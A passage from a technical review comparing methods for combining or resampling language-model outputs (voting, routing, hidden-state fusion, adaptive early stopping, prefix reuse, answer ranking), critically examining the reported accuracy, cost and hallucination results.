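One of those systems, RouterDC, uses a trained network to send each question to a single model. Another, Avengers, from *The Avengers* (2025), groups questions into clusters by the similarity of their embeddings and scores the models on each cluster. For a new question, it samples answers from models that suit the question's cluster and takes a vote. It trains no neural network and combines only finished answers.

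The table shows average accuracy in percent and running time in minutes:

| Method | Five tests used in training | Time | Three other tests | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best single model | 54.56 | 38.6 | 43.95 | 27.6 |
| Majority vote of seven models | 54.37 | 343.8 | 43.04 | 205.4 |
| RouterDC | 58.54 | 46.8 | 45.85 | 32.6 |
| Avengers | 60.30 | 51.3 | 46.56 | 37.9 |
| Mixture of Thoughts | 60.53 | 51.8 | 47.92 | 38.1 |

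Mixture of Thoughts beat the plain vote by 6.16 points in less than a sixth of the time. But the vote was a weak baseline, since it did worse than the best single model. Mixture of Thoughts took almost exactly as long as Avengers and beat it by only 0.23 points on the first five tests and 1.36 on the other three. The abstract gives these leads as 0.38% and 2.92%, which are relative figures.

The vote fell furthest behind on programming, where correct answers rarely match word for word. On HumanEval it scored 42.85%, compared with 49.39% for the best single model and 54.08% for Mixture of Thoughts. On MMLU, the vote scored slightly higher than Mixture of Thoughts (63.30% against 63.14%), although Fein-Ashley and colleagues describe their system as the best of the combined methods on that benchmark.

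The lead over Avengers is also small enough to be due to chance. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a 30% test split contains about 49. With ten outputs per problem, the 0.40-point lead on HumanEval is about two outputs out of 490. On ARC-Challenge, Avengers was ahead by 0.54 points.

The running times are hard to interpret. Run separately, the seven models took a total of 282 minutes on the first five tests and 211 on the other three. The vote took 344 and 205 minutes, so it probably ran the models one after another. Running all seven in parallel could have taken little more than the 42 minutes the slowest one needed. Mixture of Thoughts still does less work because it runs three models per question instead of seven, but the difference is a factor of 2.3, not 6.6.

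Another odd timing in the paper is that a smaller version of Mixture of Thoughts finished the first five tests in 35.5 minutes, faster than any single model, although it also runs three models per question. Differences in answer length or batching might explain this, but Fein-Ashley and colleagues don't discuss it. The smaller version was less accurate than RouterDC, scoring 58.27% on the first five tests and 45.44% on the other three.

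Mixture of Thoughts could have an advantage on the first five tests because it was trained on them. The other three tests were new to it but resembled tests in its training set. C-Eval contains Chinese exam questions, like CMMLU; PreAlgebra contains math problems, like GSM8K; and MBPP contains Python tasks, like HumanEval. C-Eval accounted for two thirds of its lead over Avengers on these three tests.

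A retest used entirely separate datasets for training and testing. The new training data included common-sense questions, math, programming and reading comprehension, but none of the Chinese exam sets. Mixture of Thoughts still beat Avengers on all five tests. Its lead averaged 0.42 points on MMLU, CMMLU and HumanEval, and 1.95 points on PreAlgebra and C-Eval. The largest lead was again on C-Eval, at 2.80 points. This is better evidence that fusion provides a benefit beyond model selection, although the retest did not include plain voting.

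These tests measured accuracy, not hallucination, and gave no credit for abstaining, so the averages don't show which system would give a user fewer false answers.

### Equal numbers of models

Chen and colleagues compared their method, LLMBoost, with a vote among the same number of models, which comes closer to giving both methods the same computation. With two models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, LLMBoost scored 1.4 to 4.7 points higher than the vote on average across arithmetic and commonsense tasks. But when only two models vote, every disagreement is a tie, so the vote can hardly improve on one model. With three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, LLMBoost's lead was 1.2 to 4.2 points.

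Averaging token probabilities was sometimes almost as accurate as LLMBoost. On the common-sense tests with two Llama 3.1 8B models, voting scored 79.7%, UniTE's token averaging 83.3% and LLMBoost 84.4%.

LLMBoost took 13.75 seconds per question, compared with 22.61 for the vote. Here too, the vote's models seem to have run one after another, because the vote took more than twice as long per token as a single model. On separate GPUs, two models could have voted in nearly the time one takes to answer, making the vote faster than LLMBoost. Mismatched tokens keep LLMBoost from combining different model families, and they also ruled out pairing Qwen2.5 7B with Qwen2.5 3B.

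Chen and colleagues did not count false answers separately either. There still seems to be no test that gives voting and hidden-state fusion the same computation, allows both to abstain, and counts false answers. Such a test would need to include both a vote among the models used in the fused system and repeated samples from the best of them.

### Stopping once the votes agree

A fixed budget of 20 samples wastes most of them on questions that the model always answers the same way. In 2023, Aggarwal and colleagues introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which draws samples one at a time and stops when the leading answer is unlikely to be overtaken. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes the rule. If the two most common answers have v₁ and v₂ votes, the software computes

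Pr(θ > 0.5), where θ follows Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1)

Here θ is the leader's true share of the votes. The Beta distribution describes how plausible each value of θ is after these votes, assuming all values were equally likely beforehand. Sampling stops once the probability passes a threshold.

With a threshold of 95%, the software stops after four matching samples, which give a probability of 96.9%. Three give only 93.8%. If one vote goes to another answer, the software needs at least seven samples in total, and if two do, at least ten. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% would need fewer than six samples on average. At 300 tokens each, that is under 1,800 tokens, compared with 6,000 for 20 samples.

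The savings are smaller when the model is unsure. Yang and colleagues point out that stopping after two samples instead of five reduces sampling by at most a factor of 2.5, while a system that detects when voting is unnecessary avoids all of the sampling in those cases.

Later methods change the stopping rule or share samples between questions:

- Early-Stopping Self-Consistency (2024) stops when the last few samples all agree. *BARS* (2026) tests it with windows of two, three and four samples. A short window can be misleading, because if two answers are equally likely, the first three samples will all match 25% of the time.
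- Difficulty-Adaptive Self-Consistency and BlendASC, which *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews, distribute computation across a set of questions, according to their estimated difficulty or uncertainty.
- The Martingale Majority Certificate offers a statistical guarantee. Checking the votes after every sample gives a rule many chances to stop on a lucky streak, and the certificate allows for this. As *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) explains, it certifies that an answer has an absolute majority, while another method, CITE, certifies that an answer is the single most common one.

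These guarantees cover only the answer a model gives most often, which may be false. If the model makes the same error in every sample, Adaptive-Consistency returns that error after four samples instead of 20.

If a system withholds answers when samples disagree, stopping early can also let more wrong answers through. When each sample has an 80% chance of giving the same wrong answer, four samples will all give it 41% of the time, while 20 samples will do so only 1% of the time.

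The user may also wait longer because, as *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) notes, these methods generate samples one after another and let each run to the end. Six samples of 300 tokens take 1,800 steps in sequence, whereas 20 such samples in parallel would take 300 steps. A compromise is to draw four samples at once and continue only if they disagree. *Funnel of Thoughts* instead abandons some samples before they are finished.

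### Reusing shared openings

Samples often begin with the same words. A model asked for the capital of Brazil may write "The capital of Brazil is Brasília" in one sample and "The capital of Brazil is the city of Brasília" in the next. Ordinary sampling computes the probabilities for the five shared opening words twice.

The Decoding Memory Pipeline of Gao and colleagues avoids this in three ways:

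1. The software stores the token scores from every finished sample. While a new sample matches the opening of a stored one, the software draws the next token from the stored scores without running the model. Once the texts diverge, it runs the model again.
2. If the stored token was the most probable one and had a probability above 80%, the software reuses it without a random draw.
3. The software compares each token's hidden state with that of the last token of the prompt. If the two are similar, it assumes that the token adds little new information and makes its choice less random in later samples.

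The first step leaves the probabilities of the answers unchanged. The other two make samples more alike, which is a risk for a method that measures disagreement.

Gao and colleagues tested the pipeline on hallucination detection with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using 400 questions from each of four datasets and ten samples per question. Sampling became 1.9 to 2.8 times faster. For Llama on TriviaQA, the time fell from 1,778 to 627 seconds. AUROC, averaged over seven detection scores, changed by −0.5 to +1.3 points on a 100-point scale.

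Individual scores varied more. SelfCheckGPT's score fell from 65.1 to 60.1 with Mistral on SQuAD, although Gao and colleagues reported that the largest loss was 2.9%. Semantic entropy's score never fell by more than one point.

Most of the reduction in computation came from the first step, which doesn't change the answers. On TriviaQA, that step alone let Llama skip 56.9% of token computations, and the other two steps raised this to 66.8%. A developer who doesn't want to risk changing the answers could therefore use only the first step.

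The prompt asked for one brief sentence, which favors the method. It would probably save a smaller share of the work on 300-token answers, because they would usually diverge early. Samples for the same question also have to be generated one after another, because each can reuse only what earlier ones stored. The software can process different questions in parallel, so the method suits a busy server better than a single user waiting for an answer. In one test, the method needed 722 MB more memory, an increase of 2.5%.

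### Choosing better from fewer samples

A correct answer may appear among the samples without winning the vote. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked who wrote the novel *Intensity*. It answered Stephen King 47 times and Dean Koontz, the correct author, 42 times.

Their method, RISC, trains a small ranking model to choose among the different answers. It uses five features:

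- the length of the answer
- the answer's vote count divided by that of the leading answer
- the distance between the answer's embedding and the average embedding of all the answers
- how far the least typical step in each reasoning path strays from the rest of that path
- how often reasoning paths to the same answer pass through similar intermediate stages

No feature is reliable alone. In the example, King had both the most votes and the embedding closest to the average, so RISC could favor Koontz only on the basis of its other features.

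Marina and colleagues tested RISC mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. PopQA asks about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The model answered these questions and those from HotpotQA without documents. The table shows how many samples a plain vote needed to match RISC's accuracy, calculated from the published savings:

| Samples with RISC | Plain vote, PopQA | Plain vote, HotpotQA | Plain vote, MATH-500 |
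|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 35 | 20 | 14 |
| 15 | 50 | 42 | 21 |

On PopQA, RISC with 18 samples was more accurate than a plain vote over 99. The reduction in samples looks large partly because plain voting gains so little from extra samples on these questions. With the same number of samples, RISC's accuracy was roughly two percentage points higher, a relative gain of about 5% to 7%. Its accuracy averaged 35.6%, so about 64% of its answers were still false if it always answered.

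The grading may explain part of the gain, because an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere. This can favor longer answers, and length was one of the most useful features on both sets of factual questions.

RISC also needs training questions with known answers. A ranker trained on HotpotQA averaged 35.0% on PopQA, nearly matching one trained on PopQA itself. But on MATH-500, rankers trained on factual questions averaged 49.9% and 52.4%, probably worse than a plain vote, while one trained on math averaged 59.8%. Marina and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

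### What reading hidden states adds

Some of the information that hidden-state detectors use is also available in the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding hidden states to a detector that already used output information raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model.

On a second task, detecting identifiers that don't exist in a knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. Hidden states worked well on their own, but the identifiers alone already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, which left little to improve. A developer who already has token probabilities should therefore measure the gain from adding hidden states before building a system that needs them.

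### The approaches side by side

The table gives costs relative to one answer from one model. The evidence comes mostly from models much smaller than the frontier models of 2026.

| Approach | Access needed | Cost | Evidence on hallucination | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, one model | Text | One full answer per sample; less with early stopping | False answers fell in five reasoning models, mostly because "I don't know" won votes | Returns a wrong answer if it is the most common one |
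| Consensus in free text | Text; token probabilities for Integrative Decoding | Several samples, plus comparing or rewriting them | More truthful answers in several tests; some methods also lost many true claims | Drops true details that few samples mention |
| Abstaining when samples disagree | Text | Several samples, plus comparing their meanings | False answers fell in all eight open models tested | Withholds correct answers and misses repeated errors |
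| Vote across models | Text from every model | At least one answer per model | Strong, similar models usually detected errors better together; most tests measured accuracy | Shared errors, and weak models that outvote a strong one |
| Selecting models, then voting | Text, plus questions for scoring the models | Samples from the selected models | Accuracy only | Depends on choosing suitable models for each question |
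| Averaging token probabilities | Token probabilities from every model | One pass per model for each token, with all weights loaded | Slightly fewer wrong answers on trivia | Badly matched tokens |
| Fusing hidden states | Weights and hidden states | One pass per model for each token, with all weights loaded; often training | Accuracy only; no separate count of false answers | Tied to particular models, and can hide disagreement |
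| Reading hidden states | Hidden states, usually with labeled answers | One answer and a small classifier | In one competition, false answers fell from 73.5% to 8.9%, and correct ones from 20.7% to 9.9% | Unreliable on unfamiliar data |
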